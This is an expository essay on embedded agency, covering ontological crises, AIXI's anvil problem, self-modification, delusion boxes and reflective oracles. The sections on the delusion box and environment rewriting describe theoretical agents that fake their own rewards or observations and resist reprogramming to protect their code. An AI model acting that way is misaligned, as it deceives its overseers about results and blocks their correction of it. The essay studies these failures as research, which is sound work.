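The agent still needs a true hypothesis that is specific enough to guarantee something useful. "Anything might happen" is always true but guarantees nothing. The robot might do well with the hypothesis that the floor and walls stay where they are and anything else can move in any way within about a metre of the floor. It could then plan routes that work whatever the cat does, without having the concept of a cat. But if the hypothesis also allows the unknown thing to block every route, all plans have the same worst case and the robot has no reason to prefer any of them. To do better, it needs to know what cats can't do, and infra-Bayesianism has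 no method for inventing the concepts needed to express that.

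## What happens to an agent's goals when its concepts change?

Suppose the cleaning robot somehow acquires the concept of a cat. Its model of the flat now contains an armchair that stays where it is and an animal that walks around at night. But its owner wrote its goal for the old model, in which "the armchair" was both the thing people sit on and the thing that moved around in the dark. The goal gives the robot 10 points for each morning the armchair is clean. The robot must now decide whether that goal is about the furniture, the cat or both, and it will try to vacuum the cat if it wrongly includes it.

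Reverse Bayesianism covers only the robot's probabilities, but the robot also needs a rule for its utilities. When an agent's utility function uses terms that its new model of the world lacks, the agent is in an ontological crisis. It can't score the outcomes of its plans, so it can't choose between them until it resolves the crisis.

The term "ontological crisis" comes from de Blanc (2011), *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. The paper's main example is an agent that has learned classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. Then a quantum model replaces the classical one. In the new model, atoms are not fundamental, have no clear boundaries, and may not appear at all. The agent now predicts better, but it can no longer calculate the temperature it was built to control.

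A programmer who writes a goal by hand has to write it in an ontology the programmer understands. An agent that could never move beyond that ontology would avoid the crisis, but de Blanc points out that it would not be very powerful.

### A machine that makes diamonds

In *Diamond maximizer*, the MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) chose a sharply defined goal to show that vague goals aren't the only source of trouble. The task is to write a program that would make as much diamond as possible, given practically unlimited computing power. A carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons. Diamond consists of carbon atoms each covalently bonded to exactly four others, and utility is the total time that carbon atoms spend in this state.

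In a simpler version, the agent's computer is safely outside the world and there are no similar agents. Yudkowsky thinks the main difficulty left is ontology identification, which means finding the parts of the agent's model that correspond to the things its goal is about. Paul Christiano commented that even the diamond problem might not be much easier than the one people care about.

AIXI would not help. One of its programs might simulate the whole world atom by atom, but Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* points out that no general rule exists for finding the diamonds in that simulation.

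Arbital next considers an agent whose hypotheses are all universes of classical atoms. Each atom has a type (carbon is type 6) and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The agent's utility function counts the type-6 atoms bonded to exactly four other type-6 atoms. Suppose someone who knew only the physics of 1900 had built this agent, and the agent then saw the results of quantum experiments. None of its hypotheses contains a nucleus. The simplest one that fits the results is a universe of classical atoms containing an enormous computer, which simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's webcam. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the universe outside the simulation, and its behavior in our universe is hard to predict.

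This is the same mistake as in the moving armchair example, but here it affects what the agent wants as well as what it believes. An agent that gives probability 0 to every universe without fundamental carbon atoms acts exactly like one that believes in such universes and doesn't care what happens in them.

A sensible agent would decide that carbon atoms had been nuclei with six protons all along, and keep making diamonds. Arbital calls this utility rebinding and gives no formula for it. Writing the goal in terms of today's physics would only postpone the problem, since physicists may yet find something more fundamental than quarks. An agent with limited computing power would also face the problem much earlier, because it could find a more efficient way to represent diamond before discovering any new physics.

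### Goals about sensor readings

AIXI never has an ontological crisis. Its goal is to maximize its rewards, which are part of its input. The goal stays well defined even if AIXI replaces its whole picture of the world, because every model it might adopt has to predict the same kind of input. De Blanc notes that humans and other animals also rely partly on learning from rewards.

De Blanc nevertheless finds the approach unsatisfactory. People build agents to change the world, and a reward is only a proxy for those changes, so an agent may try to manipulate whatever produces the reward. In Arbital's example, an AIXI that wants to see pictures of diamonds could build a machine that takes over its webcam and shows it such pictures.

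A programmer might try to combine the two approaches by keeping the old model only for scoring. The agent would plan with its new model but try to maximize the utility that the old model infers from its sensor readings. This goal never needs translating, because it depends only on the readings. But the agent gave up the old model because it was wrong. The old model would still assign points for a clean cat, and it could not score readings that were impossible according to it.

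### A corridor with a fifth cell

De Blanc proposes translating the goal. The method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step in these models, the agent acts, the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the action and the previous state, and the agent gets a sensor reading that depends on the new state.

In the test case, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and if it tries to move past an end it stays where it is. Its sensor shows whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. (It could find this out by starting at the left end, moving right three times and still not seeing the right end.)

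The translation needs a map φ from each new state to the old states. The map can be probabilistic, so a new state may correspond to two old ones with probability one half each. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it maps to, weighted by probability. De Blanc wants the map to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. It should match the models perfectly if they differ only in those names, and nearly perfectly if they are almost identical apart from the names.

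To find such a map, de Blanc adds a second map ψ from old states to new ones, and asks how well each model can stand in for the other. Let T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ be the tables of probabilities for moving between states after action x in the old and new models, and let A₀ and A₁ be the tables of probabilities for sensor readings. The best maps are the ones that minimize

$$\sum_x D(T_1^x\,\|\,\psi T_0^x\phi)+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi)+\sum_x D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\psi)+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\psi).$$

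D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, added up over the columns of each table. For one pair of distributions p and q, it is

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

It is 0 if they are the same, and infinite if q rules out something that p allows.

Read from right to left, ψT₀ˣφ translates a state of the new model into the old model, predicts the effect of action x there, and translates the result back. The first sum compares this with the new model's direct prediction. The second term does the same for sensor readings, and the other two repeat both comparisons in the opposite direction.

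De Blanc searched for the best maps by hill climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small improvements. Different starts led to different results, and the map below came from the best of ten runs. The last column shows the result of applying the same map to a different goal, the goal of standing in the third old cell.

| New cell | Matching old cell | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if the goal is old cell 3 |
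|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) | 1 | 0 |

The agent therefore goes to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. The models don't match perfectly. If the agent is in the middle cell and moves right, the new model predicts cell 4 with certainty, but predicting by way of the old model gives cell 4 a probability of only about 0.36 and the right end about 0.50.

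The right end is an easy goal to translate because the sensor detects it. If φ matched new cell 4 to the old right end, it would predict the reading "right end" in a cell where the sensor shows "neither", and the divergence would be infinite. The goal in the last column is harder to translate. Old cell 3 was one step from the right end and two steps from the left end, but these are different cells in the new corridor, and the map favours the first. That is correct if the programmer cared about the distance to the right end rather than the left, but neither model contains this information.

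De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is intractable for large ontologies. A model built from twenty yes-or-no facts has about a million states, so a map between two such models has about a trillion entries. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same, and it doesn't cover continuous models or models with time steps of different lengths.

The case for preferring near-perfect matches is that both models describe the same reality and so should resemble each other. Models of corridors with four and five cells do, but it is much less clear that classical and quantum physics do. De Blanc also imagines that, before switching the agent on, programmers would translate its goal into every ontology it might adopt, but they could do this only for ontologies they had already thought of.

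### Concepts that survive a change of model

A programmer could try to write a goal in concepts that any good model would have to contain, instead of repairing the goal after its concepts have gone. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about when such concepts exist. A latent is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations without measuring it directly, such as the bias of a die. In the theorem, two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latents. Alice wants to be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew Bob's could work out hers. Levine describes the result as a first answer to whether an alien mind could have concepts that ours can't express.

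A toy example from Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary condensation*, is small enough to check by hand. A coin toss picks a topic, either animals or tools. Each word is then picked independently: "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. Alice sees two words, and her latent Λ is the topic. It meets two conditions:

- Mediation: given the latent, the observations are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ). Once Alice knows that the topic is animals, hearing that the first word is "cat" doesn't help her guess the second.
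- Redundancy: each observation is enough to determine the latent, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Either word by itself reveals the topic.

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent natural if it meets both conditions. Their theorem assumes that Alice's and Bob's latents both satisfy mediation. Under that assumption, Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of any latent Bob might use if and only if hers is natural.

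The "if" part holds because Bob's latent must account for everything the two words reveal about each other. Each word reveals the topic, so Bob's latent must contain it. For the "only if" part, Bob could use the first word itself as his latent. This satisfies mediation, because once Bob knows the first word, the second can't reveal anything more about it. He could also use the second word. So if Alice's latent is a function of whatever Bob uses, she must be able to recover it from either word alone, which is the redundancy condition.

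Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. Suppose two sensors each show 0 or 1 and agree three times in four. Neither reading determines the other, so only a constant could be redundant, and a constant doesn't explain why they tend to agree. But the theorem allows small errors. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The second batch nearly always shows which side came up more often in the first, leaving 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average. By the theorem, knowing the coin's bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the same thing.

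The theorem is about predictions, but it could help with some goals, including the one in de Blanc's physics example. Temperature is Wentworth and Lorell's standard case of an approximately natural latent. Any sizable part of a gas in equilibrium gives a precise estimate of the temperature, and distant parts are nearly independent given that temperature. Suppose the agent's quantum model makes the same predictions as the classical one about instruments in two parts of the gas, and fully explains how their readings are related. Temperature must then be close to a function of the new model's latents, even if that model has no atoms, so a goal about temperature would still have a meaning.

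The theorem shows only that that function exists, so the agent would still have to find it. The theorem also requires that the two models divide the data into the same two observations and agree about them. The models may disagree about everything else, as an old and a new theory usually do. Many goals aren't about natural latents. The total amount of diamond in the universe isn't a natural latent, because examining one region doesn't reveal how much diamond there is in the others. "This stone is diamond" is a better candidate, since any small piece of the stone would show that it is diamond.

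Wentworth and Lorell also argue that minds share many concepts in practice. A child can learn a word from a handful of examples, so the child must have narrowed down the likely meanings before hearing it. Different neural networks often develop similar internal representations. If most useful concepts are shared in this way, ontological crises will usually be mild. But this evidence comes from humans and from networks trained largely on data that humans produced or selected, so it is weaker evidence about an agent that has just discovered new physics.

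### Condensation

A world-model has many overlapping concepts, but the theorem about natural latents covers them one at a time. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, from 2025, covers whole systems of concepts. Demski (2025) explains it in *Condensation* with the example of an information desk. The clerks keep their information in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of them. The clerks' only aim is to minimize the amount of text they fetch, so they should put material relevant to several questions in its own notebook to avoid fetching it twice.

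Kirchner applies this to three words on the same topic. They contain four bits of information, one for the topic and one for each word choice. The table shows how many bits the clerk must fetch under different filing systems.

| Filing system | Word 1 | Words 1 and 2 | Words 2 and 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each word separately | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Topic tagged for words 2 and 3 only | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
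| Topic tagged for all three words | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Lowest possible | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

A condensation is perfect if it reaches the lowest possible cost for every set of questions, as the third system does. Eisenstat proved that if two condensations of the same data are perfect, then for any set of questions, everything that one system files under that set or under larger sets containing it determines the corresponding material in the other system, and vice versa. Any perfect system for the three words must therefore file the topic, or something equivalent, under all three. An approximate version of the theorem covers systems whose costs are close to the minimum.

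Condensation requires both agents to organize their information well, and for the same set of questions. In this respect it makes a stronger assumption about the agents. Alice's guarantee held even if Bob's concepts were clumsy, as long as they explained the connection between the observations. Like the theorem about natural latents, the result is about what agents know and doesn't directly apply to what they want. It could still help translate a goal, because a goal about the topic would have a counterpart in any well-organized model of the words.

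Some data have no condensation that is close to perfect. Demski also considers the theory a poor model of thinking, because it ignores how much computation is needed and its rule for fetching notebooks is artificial. *Research directions in condensation* (2026) looks for weaker conditions that would cover more cases. One test case is a random walk. Suppose one agent remembers the walk's position at steps 25, 50 and 75, and another remembers it at steps 20, 40 and 70. The agents remember no step in common, but a few positions from one memory are enough for a fair estimate of any position in the other. If an agent changed from the first system to the second, a goal about one old concept would become a goal about several new ones.

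The theory also has no method for finding a good system. Kirchner used its scoring rule to compare ways of extracting concepts from the internal activity of small language models. Sparse autoencoders, which find features that are rarely active, did best on the openings of children's stories and on artificial data with seven known shared concepts, where they got 86% of the way to the true concepts' score. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, did better when the shared concept was a choice among fifty words. Kirchner did not test whether two systems with good scores contain the same concepts, so the experiment leaves Eisenstat's main claim untested on real models.

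### Does carbon-14 count?

Even an accurate translation can leave the agent with a choice about what to value. An agent that learns about nuclei discovers that some carbon atoms, called carbon-14, have two more neutrons than most. They form the same bonds as other carbon atoms, but the agent still has to decide whether they count as carbon for the purpose of making diamonds. Yudkowsky's definition settles this by allowing any number of neutrons, but only because he already knew about neutrons when he wrote it. A goal written before neutrons were discovered would not specify whether carbon-14 counts. Alice and Bob could agree on every prediction about carbon-14 and still disagree about whether to count it.

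Arbital compares this to asking how much people should care about chimpanzees. Someone who values persons and thinks of a person as an indivisible whole may never have had to consider the question. Once they think of minds as made of parts, they can see that chimpanzees have some of the parts and lack others, such as the ability to use recursive language. No further fact about brains determines how much the missing parts matter.

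An agent that was unsure could ask its programmers, but it would need a definition of "programmer", which could fail in the same way. If the definition mentions carbon atoms and the agent's new model contains only quantum fields, the agent may not know whom to ask.

People have ontological crises too. Arbital suggests that someone who despairs on learning that people are "only atoms" is having one, because they can't find the friends they care about in a description of particles. De Blanc proposes studying how humans reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes, since an agent built to promote those values might need to reinterpret them in the same way.

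## How does an agent go wrong by treating itself as outside the world?

AIXI avoids most of the difficulties described so far, but its formula doesn't include the computer it runs on. Bensinger predicted that if someone ran AIXI on an impossibly powerful computer inside a robot, and rewarded the robot for scientific discoveries, it would drop an anvil on its own head to see what happened.

Critics also expect a dualistic agent to misjudge changes to its own program and to tamper with its inputs instead of improving the world. These failures come from different assumptions, and AIXI's defenders have answered some criticisms better than others.

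### The anvil problem

AIXI plans by comparing possible futures, and every future in its formula runs to the agent's last turn. AIXI therefore seems to plan as though observations will keep arriving until then, whatever it does. If it has only ever seen a laboratory, it may expect to keep seeing the laboratory after an anvil crushes the computer it runs on. If it has learned about its camera, it may even expect a clearer view once the lens is destroyed.

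Bensinger discusses possible repairs in *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue between Rob, who speaks for Bensinger and Yudkowsky, and Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI. Xia proposes that the programs AIXI considers could print 2 for death as well as the usual 0 and 1. Rob replies that AIXI would never seriously expect a 2. A program that prints everything seen so far and then switches to 2 needs an extra instruction, so it starts with less weight than one without the switch. AIXI has never died, so its experience can't make up the difference.

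This argument has a gap. Rob asserts, without proof, that any program that correctly predicts the robot's destruction has a simpler rival that fits the past equally well but gets the destruction wrong. However, a program could predict AIXI's observations by simulating the whole room, including the robot, and reading the signal in the cable from the robot's camera. It would need no special rule for death, because the simulated anvil would cut the cable. A program in which the pictures continued after the anvil crushed the camera might well be longer. A commenter who had discussed the problem with Hutter reported that Hutter expects AIXI to learn about its hardware by watching itself through its own camera, much as people see their own hands when they write.

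### Death as missing probability

AIXI may not need a symbol for death. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, point out that some of the programs it considers print for a while and then compute forever without printing anything more. AIXI's probabilities for its next percept (an observation and its reward) can therefore add up to less than 1. After a history h and an action a, the shortfall is

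$$L(h,a)=1-\sum_{e}\nu(e\mid h,a)$$

where ν is the agent's model of the environment and e ranges over the possible percepts. Say the model gives probability 0.5 to one percept and 0.3 to the only other. The missing 0.2 is the probability that nothing arrives. Martin and colleagues interpret this as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. An agent in this theory is a rule that turns a history ending in a percept into an action, so if no percept arrives, it never acts again.

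"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" proves that missing probability affects an agent's choices exactly as an inescapable state with a constant reward of 0 would. Either way, death adds nothing to the expected total reward, so AIXI values death at 0 even though nobody specified that value.

This makes its behaviour depend on whether a constant is added to every reward, which normally doesn't matter. Suppose a robot can either earn 0.7 a turn for ten turns or step off a cliff and die. Staying is worth 7 and jumping is worth 0, so it stays. If we subtract 1 from every reward, staying is worth −3 and jumping is still worth 0, so the robot jumps. If both options lasted ten turns, each would lose 10 points and the robot would still stay, but jumping loses nothing because the robot gets no rewards after it dies.

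Martin and colleagues prove general versions of both results for an agent that knows its environment. The agent avoids certain death if rewards are never negative and it has something to gain by living, and it seeks death if rewards are always negative. They tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device, since the agent would destroy itself once it was competent enough to find a way, but they admit that a suicidal agent would pose risks of its own.

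AIXI has to learn how dangerous its environment is, and it can learn only while it is alive. Suppose it gives equal probability to two worlds that differ in one respect: the first kills it with probability 0.1 on every turn, and the second never does. Each turn it survives multiplies the odds of the risky world by 0.9. After fifty turns the odds are about 194 to 1 in favour of the safe world, even if the risky one is real. The inference is fair, because if half of all agents start in each world, about 194 of every 195 that survive fifty turns are in the safe one. But a surviving agent in the risky world can't discover that it is an exception, because the only event that would favour the risky world is its own death. Martin and colleagues prove that in any computable environment, if AIXI keeps surviving, its estimate of the chance of dying on the next turn goes to zero, whatever the true risk.

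A cautious AIXI avoids this false confidence. If one action is safe and another leads off a cliff, an AIXI that never goes near the cliff sees exactly what it would see if the cliff were harmless. Its experience doesn't favour either hypothesis, so it still thinks the cliff may be deadly.

Bensinger's claim is therefore wrong if it means that AIXI has no hypotheses in which it dies. But these theorems don't show that AIXI would expect an anvil to kill it before it had dropped one on itself. They also assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, which is false for any world that contains AIXI.

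### Can training make up for it?

Some of Xia's proposals don't require AIXI to understand death. Its programmers could lower its reward whenever it lifts an anvil or goes near a volcano, until it avoids every plausible danger. They could also arrange near misses, such as holding a magnet to a fuse to slow the robot's right arm, so that AIXI builds up an accurate picture of its hardware before they set it free.

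Rob thinks this would work only for simple dangers. A robot that looks for cures for cancer can learn to stay away from cliffs altogether, but one that rescues mountaineers has to work at the edge, where one wrong step is fatal. AIXI would also learn what its programmers think is dangerous, and they may be wrong. It might notice that punishments come only when someone's hand is near the button, and expect none when it is alone. It might also suspect that there is a large reward at the bottom of the cliff. Small punishments at the top don't rule this out, so a curious agent would jump to find out.

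Near misses can mislead AIXI too. Some people believe that damage to part of the brain impairs the mind but that destroying the whole brain frees it, and AIXI could reach the same conclusion about its computer. Xia suggests starting AIXI in a simulated hell, so that it expects to return there if it loses its body. Rob replies that AIXI will find this belief false if it tests it, and that if fear prevents the test, the same fear may keep AIXI from other things it ought to do.

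In comments to Bensinger, one AIXI researcher made the more basic objection that any learner may drop an anvil on itself if it hasn't yet learned that this is bad. One reader of the dialogue added that without constant supervision, their children would have been badly hurt or killed by such mistakes. On this view, the anvil problem comes from learning by trial and error in a world where some errors can't be undone. Even an agent that knew it was part of the world would still need some source of knowledge about anvils.

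Bensinger answers that people get much of this knowledge from seeing what happens to others. Someone who has seen an anvil crush another person can infer that it would crush them too, because they know that they and the other person are the same kind of thing. AIXI can't fully recognise another AIXI as its own kind, since none of the programs it considers is an AIXI. But it may not have to, because if it has seen anvils crush other robots' cameras and has learned that its own pictures come from a similar camera, it has good reason to expect the pictures to stop if an anvil falls on that camera.

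The remaining question in the anvil problem is how soon AIXI would find the right hypothesis, and neither side has proved anything about that. The same uncertainty applies to any agent that starts with little knowledge of the world.

### Changes to the agent's own program

The second charge is that AIXI's formula also assumes the agent will always pick the best available action on later turns, whatever happens in its environment. But a magnet near a real robot's memory might change how the robot chooses.

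The same AIXI researcher replied that AIXI can represent many such changes as changes in the environment. Suppose a fault swaps the robot's left-arm and right-arm commands after turn 718. A world with this swap is a computable environment, so AIXI can learn about the fault. Similarly, if a blow would leave the robot turning left forever, AIXI can represent a world in which its commands have no effect after the blow. AIXI would wrongly think that it was still choosing, but it could correctly predict what the robot would do and how little reward it would get.

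The reply works less well for improvements. A robot with a small computer plans badly and would benefit from a faster one. But if it uses AIXI's formula, it assumes that all its later choices will be the best possible, so it sees no benefit in a computer that would help it choose. *Failures of an embodied AIXI* gives another example, a trading game in which one agent will deal only with a partner that rewrites its own code to guarantee the trade. AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI that limits the length and running time of the programs it considers, can't do this because its outputs can't change its code.

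Someone could connect AIXItl's outputs to its code, but then it might stop being AIXItl after the first turn. One commenter expected the replacement to be useless, because AIXItl would have no good model of what its changes would do. The commenter added that any agent without detailed prior knowledge of its environment would have the same problem.

Orseau and Ring (2011), in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, drop the assumption that the program is fixed. Their agents can rewrite their own code, and the environment can read the code but not change it. They test these agents with the Simpleton Gambit, which offers an agent a very high reward for turning itself into a program that can only take one default action.

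LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* explains that a utility-maximizing agent should accept a genuine offer to rewrite itself as a simpleton, which can no longer choose, if the reward is greater than anything it could otherwise earn. If a robot expects 0.5 a turn for the next 100 turns and is offered 1 a turn instead, accepting is worth 100 and refusing is worth 50. But if the offer may be a trick that leaves the simpleton with nothing, the robot should accept only if it is more than 50% sure that the offer is real. If it accepts and the offer is a trick, it can't correct the mistake, because it has given up the ability to choose. In this sense an agent that can rewrite itself is mortal, even if nothing else can harm it.

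To weigh such an offer, an agent needs to predict how its new code would behave. A companion paper by Ring and Orseau, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, also from 2011, has a formula for this. Slightly simplified, the value of action a after history h is

$$v(h,a)=\sum_{o}\rho(o\mid h,a)\,\big[\,w\,u(h')+v(h',\,c(h'))\,\big]$$

Here ρ gives the probability of each observation o, h′ is the history with a and o added, u is the agent's utility, and w is the weight the agent gives to that turn. The observation includes c, the code that the agent will run next. This formula uses c(h′), the action that the new code would take, where AIXI's would use the best next action. An agent that plans this way can work out what it would gain from a better program and what it would lose by becoming a simpleton.

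This formula removes the assumption behind the second charge, but it puts only the agent's code inside the world. An infinitely fast device outside the world runs that code, so thinking takes no time and produces no heat. The agent therefore still couldn't make sense of Soares's box of prizes, where a computer that runs hot destroys the reward.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau also study agents that can control what they see, using a device called a delusion box that sits between the agent and the rest of the world. On each turn, the agent sends an ordinary action to the world and a program to the box. The box runs the program on whatever the world sends back and passes the result to the agent. The initial program changes nothing, but the cleaning robot could replace it with one that shows a spotless floor and a perfect dust score.

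Ring and Orseau compare four agents, all modelled on AIXI but with different utility functions.

| Agent | What it wants | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | High rewards | Sets its reward to the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that meet its goal, as soon as possible | Produces those observations itself |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its inputs | Feeds itself inputs that are easy to predict |
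| Knowledge-seeking | To rule out as many possible environments as it can | Does not use it consistently |

The reinforcement-learning agent doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. Let p be its probability that it does, and let r be the average reward it would earn honestly, on a scale from 0 to 1. Trying to use the box is worth at least p. Not using it is worth at most pr + (1 − p), even if the agent would earn a perfect score in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box by the time

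$$p>\frac{1}{2-r}.$$

An agent that earns 0.5 honestly will use it once it is two-thirds sure, and one that earns 0.9 may wait until it is 91% sure.

The goal-seeking agent can turn to the box much sooner. Each turn of delay halves the value of reaching its goal. If three turns of fake observations would meet the goal and the real work takes ten, faking it is worth 2⁷ = 128 times as much, so the agent will use the box even if it thinks the box has only a 1 in 100 chance of working.

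The knowledge-seeking agent has the opposite incentive. It would learn nothing from pictures it had programmed itself, but it could still learn from the world behind the box. Ring and Orseau suggest that such an agent may be the best suited to general intelligence in the real world. But it would make a poor cleaner, because it would lose interest in the floor once it had learned all it could there.

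This failure comes from defining the agents' goals by their inputs, not from a false belief about where they are, since they understand their situation well. Even the goal-seeking agent's goal is about observations, not about the floor. A designer can safely define goals this way only if the agent can't interfere with its inputs, as when a player can't reach behind the screen.

Bill Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes defining the utility function on the agent's model of the world instead. A robot with such a utility function would predict that using the delusion box would make the floor look clean but leave it dirty, so it would give the plan a low score. This requires an accurate model, but Hibbard argues that an agent without one has more immediate problems, such as trying to dry its hair with a pistol that it mistakes for a hair dryer.

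Hibbard's proposal answers the third charge in the case of the box. It also brings back the ontology identification problem, because the designer now has to specify which part of the robot's model represents the floor, and keep doing so as the model changes.

### When the world can rewrite the agent

So far, using the delusion box has carried no risk for the agents. Ring and Orseau next let the environment change the agent's code as well as read it. For comparison, they add a survival agent, which gets 1 point for every turn on which its code is still the original.

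The survival agent can become too cautious to learn. Suppose that whenever it presses button 0, the environment deletes the agent's code for one turn and then restores it. Once the agent thinks this is likely enough, it never presses 0 again. If the button later becomes harmless, or even useful, the agent will never find out.

The reinforcement-learning agent comes to behave like the survival agent. Ring and Orseau consider a special case in which the environment can replace the agent's code only with a simpleton that sets its own reward to 0. While its code is intact, the agent can use the box to give itself the maximum reward on every turn. It then gets 1 point for each turn it survives and nothing afterwards, exactly as the survival agent does. The cleaning robot would give itself a perfect dust score and devote all its effort to stopping anyone from reprogramming it. It could still see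 the room, since it only has to falsify the reward.

The prediction-seeking agent also wants to protect its code, but to make its inputs predictable it has to block out the world, and then it can't see danger coming. The goal-seeking agent has to weigh the same risks. It might first make itself safe by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and then use the box. If the real goal is easy and safe to reach, it might just pursue that goal instead. The knowledge-seeking agent protects its code too, but survival isn't enough for it, because it can survive a turn and still learn nothing.

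Ring and Orseau present most of these conclusions as "statements" with supporting arguments, not as theorems, and their argument about the reinforcement-learning agent covers only a special case. But the same reasoning applies to any agent that can give itself the highest possible score for as long as it keeps running. Such an agent has a reason to resist reprogramming, and teaching it that it is part of the world increases the danger, because it then knows what it has to protect.

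### Joint AIXI

AIXI's hypotheses have to explain the percepts but take the actions as given. The most direct way to put AIXI inside its world would be to make each hypothesis explain both. Wyeth and Hutter study such an agent, which they call joint AIXI.

Joint AIXI applies a universal distribution ξ, of the same kind as the Solomonoff prior, to the whole sequence of actions and percepts. After a history h and an action a, it gives percept e the probability

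$$P(e\mid h,a)=\frac{\xi(h\,a\,e)}{\xi(h\,a)}$$

and it chooses actions to maximize expected reward, as AIXI does. The difference is that its own actions are now evidence about the world. Suppose one program describes a world in which the robot always turns left, and another describes a world in which it always turns right. When joint AIXI turns left, the first program gains weight and the second drops out. Ordinary AIXI would learn nothing about the world from the turn itself, only from what it saw afterwards.

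The agent produces half of this sequence, the actions, and joint AIXI is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so the usual guarantee for computable sources doesn't apply. So Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions, and ask whether the agent can still learn to predict the percepts.

In their simple test environment, the agent chooses 0 or 1, and the environment copies the digit back as its reward. A history might begin 00 11 11 00 11, and the predictor has to guess the second digit of each pair. An earlier theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane implies that for some sequence of actions, the probability the predictor gives to the correct copy keeps falling below 1 by at least some fixed amount, however long the sequence goes on. The probability it gives to the whole series of copies therefore shrinks to zero.

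Ordinary AIXI can't fail in this way. Copying is one of its hypotheses, and it takes the actions as given, so the probability it assigns to the whole series never falls below that hypothesis's prior weight.

Joint AIXI's predictor learns much better when its probabilities are normalised. Like AIXI's, they can add up to less than 1. Normalisation divides the probability of each possible next digit by their sum, so that they add up to exactly 1. For example, if the predictor gives 0.6 to the correct digit and 0.001 to the wrong one, leaving 0.399 unassigned, normalisation raises the probability of the correct digit to 0.6/0.601, or about 0.998. Wyeth and Hutter show that the normalised predictor learns every deterministic environment that goes on responding forever, in the sense that its probability for the correct percept converges to 1, whatever actions the adversary picks.

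Normalisation is enough to fix the predictions in the copying environment, so the original predictor must have kept giving significant weight to the possibility that no digit would come at all, and little to the wrong digit. In Martin and colleagues' terms, joint AIXI repeatedly assigns a substantial probability to dying, in a world that only copies its actions. The normalised predictor avoids this mistake because it always predicts another percept, but it therefore cannot represent its own death.

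Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the normalised predictor can learn environments that involve chance, though they think it probably can't when an adversary picks the actions. They also have no result on how fast it learns, whereas ordinary AIXI learns quickly.

None of this proves that joint AIXI fails as an agent. An adversary constructs the sequence that defeats its predictor, but joint AIXI would choose its own actions and may never produce such a sequence. In the copying environment, it gets a reward of 1 whenever it chooses 1. If it always did so, the history would be an endless row of 1s, which even the original predictor would soon learn. It is still unknown whether joint AIXI would choose well, there or in any other reasonable environment. Researchers had presumed that it would not, so they built a version of AIXI around reflective oracles, which allow an agent's hypotheses to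 include worlds with agents like itself.

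## Can an agent hold hypotheses about a world that contains it?

If someone could run AIXI inside the cleaning robot, none of AIXI's programs would describe the flat exactly, because the flat would contain AIXI and no program can compute what AIXI does. The robot's real computer, by contrast, is much weaker than the world around it, so it can't store or run a complete model of the flat. Researchers have a good solution for agents that are too powerful for their own hypotheses to describe, but much less progress has been made on agents that are too small to model their world.

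### Too small or too powerful

A memory of n bits has 2ⁿ possible states, and a world of N bits has 2ᴺ. If the memory is only part of the world, N is larger than n, and the agent can't have a separate memory state for each state of the world. An agent with 1,000 bits of memory in a world of 1,010 bits must lump states of the world together in groups of about a thousand.

An agent can save space by storing a short program that generates the world, such as the laws of nature and a simple starting point. But it would then have to run the program, and a simulation that kept up with the world would have to include the computer running it. That computer would have to simulate itself simulating the world, and so on. Soares points out that Solomonoff's method avoids this regress only by being larger than its environment.

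Agents with unlimited computing power face a different obstacle, which is that they can't always predict each other. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, imagine that both players are deterministic programs that know each other's code. If each runs the other's code to predict its move, neither ever finishes. A cleverer method of prediction wouldn't help either. If the first player were going to show heads, the second would foresee this and show tails, but then the first would foresee that and show tails too.

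Giving a player more computing power doesn't enable it to predict an equally powerful opponent. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that can tell whether any ordinary program will ever stop. A player with this device could predict any ordinary program, but not an opponent that also had one. AIXI has the same difficulty predicting a second AIXI.

### Random answers

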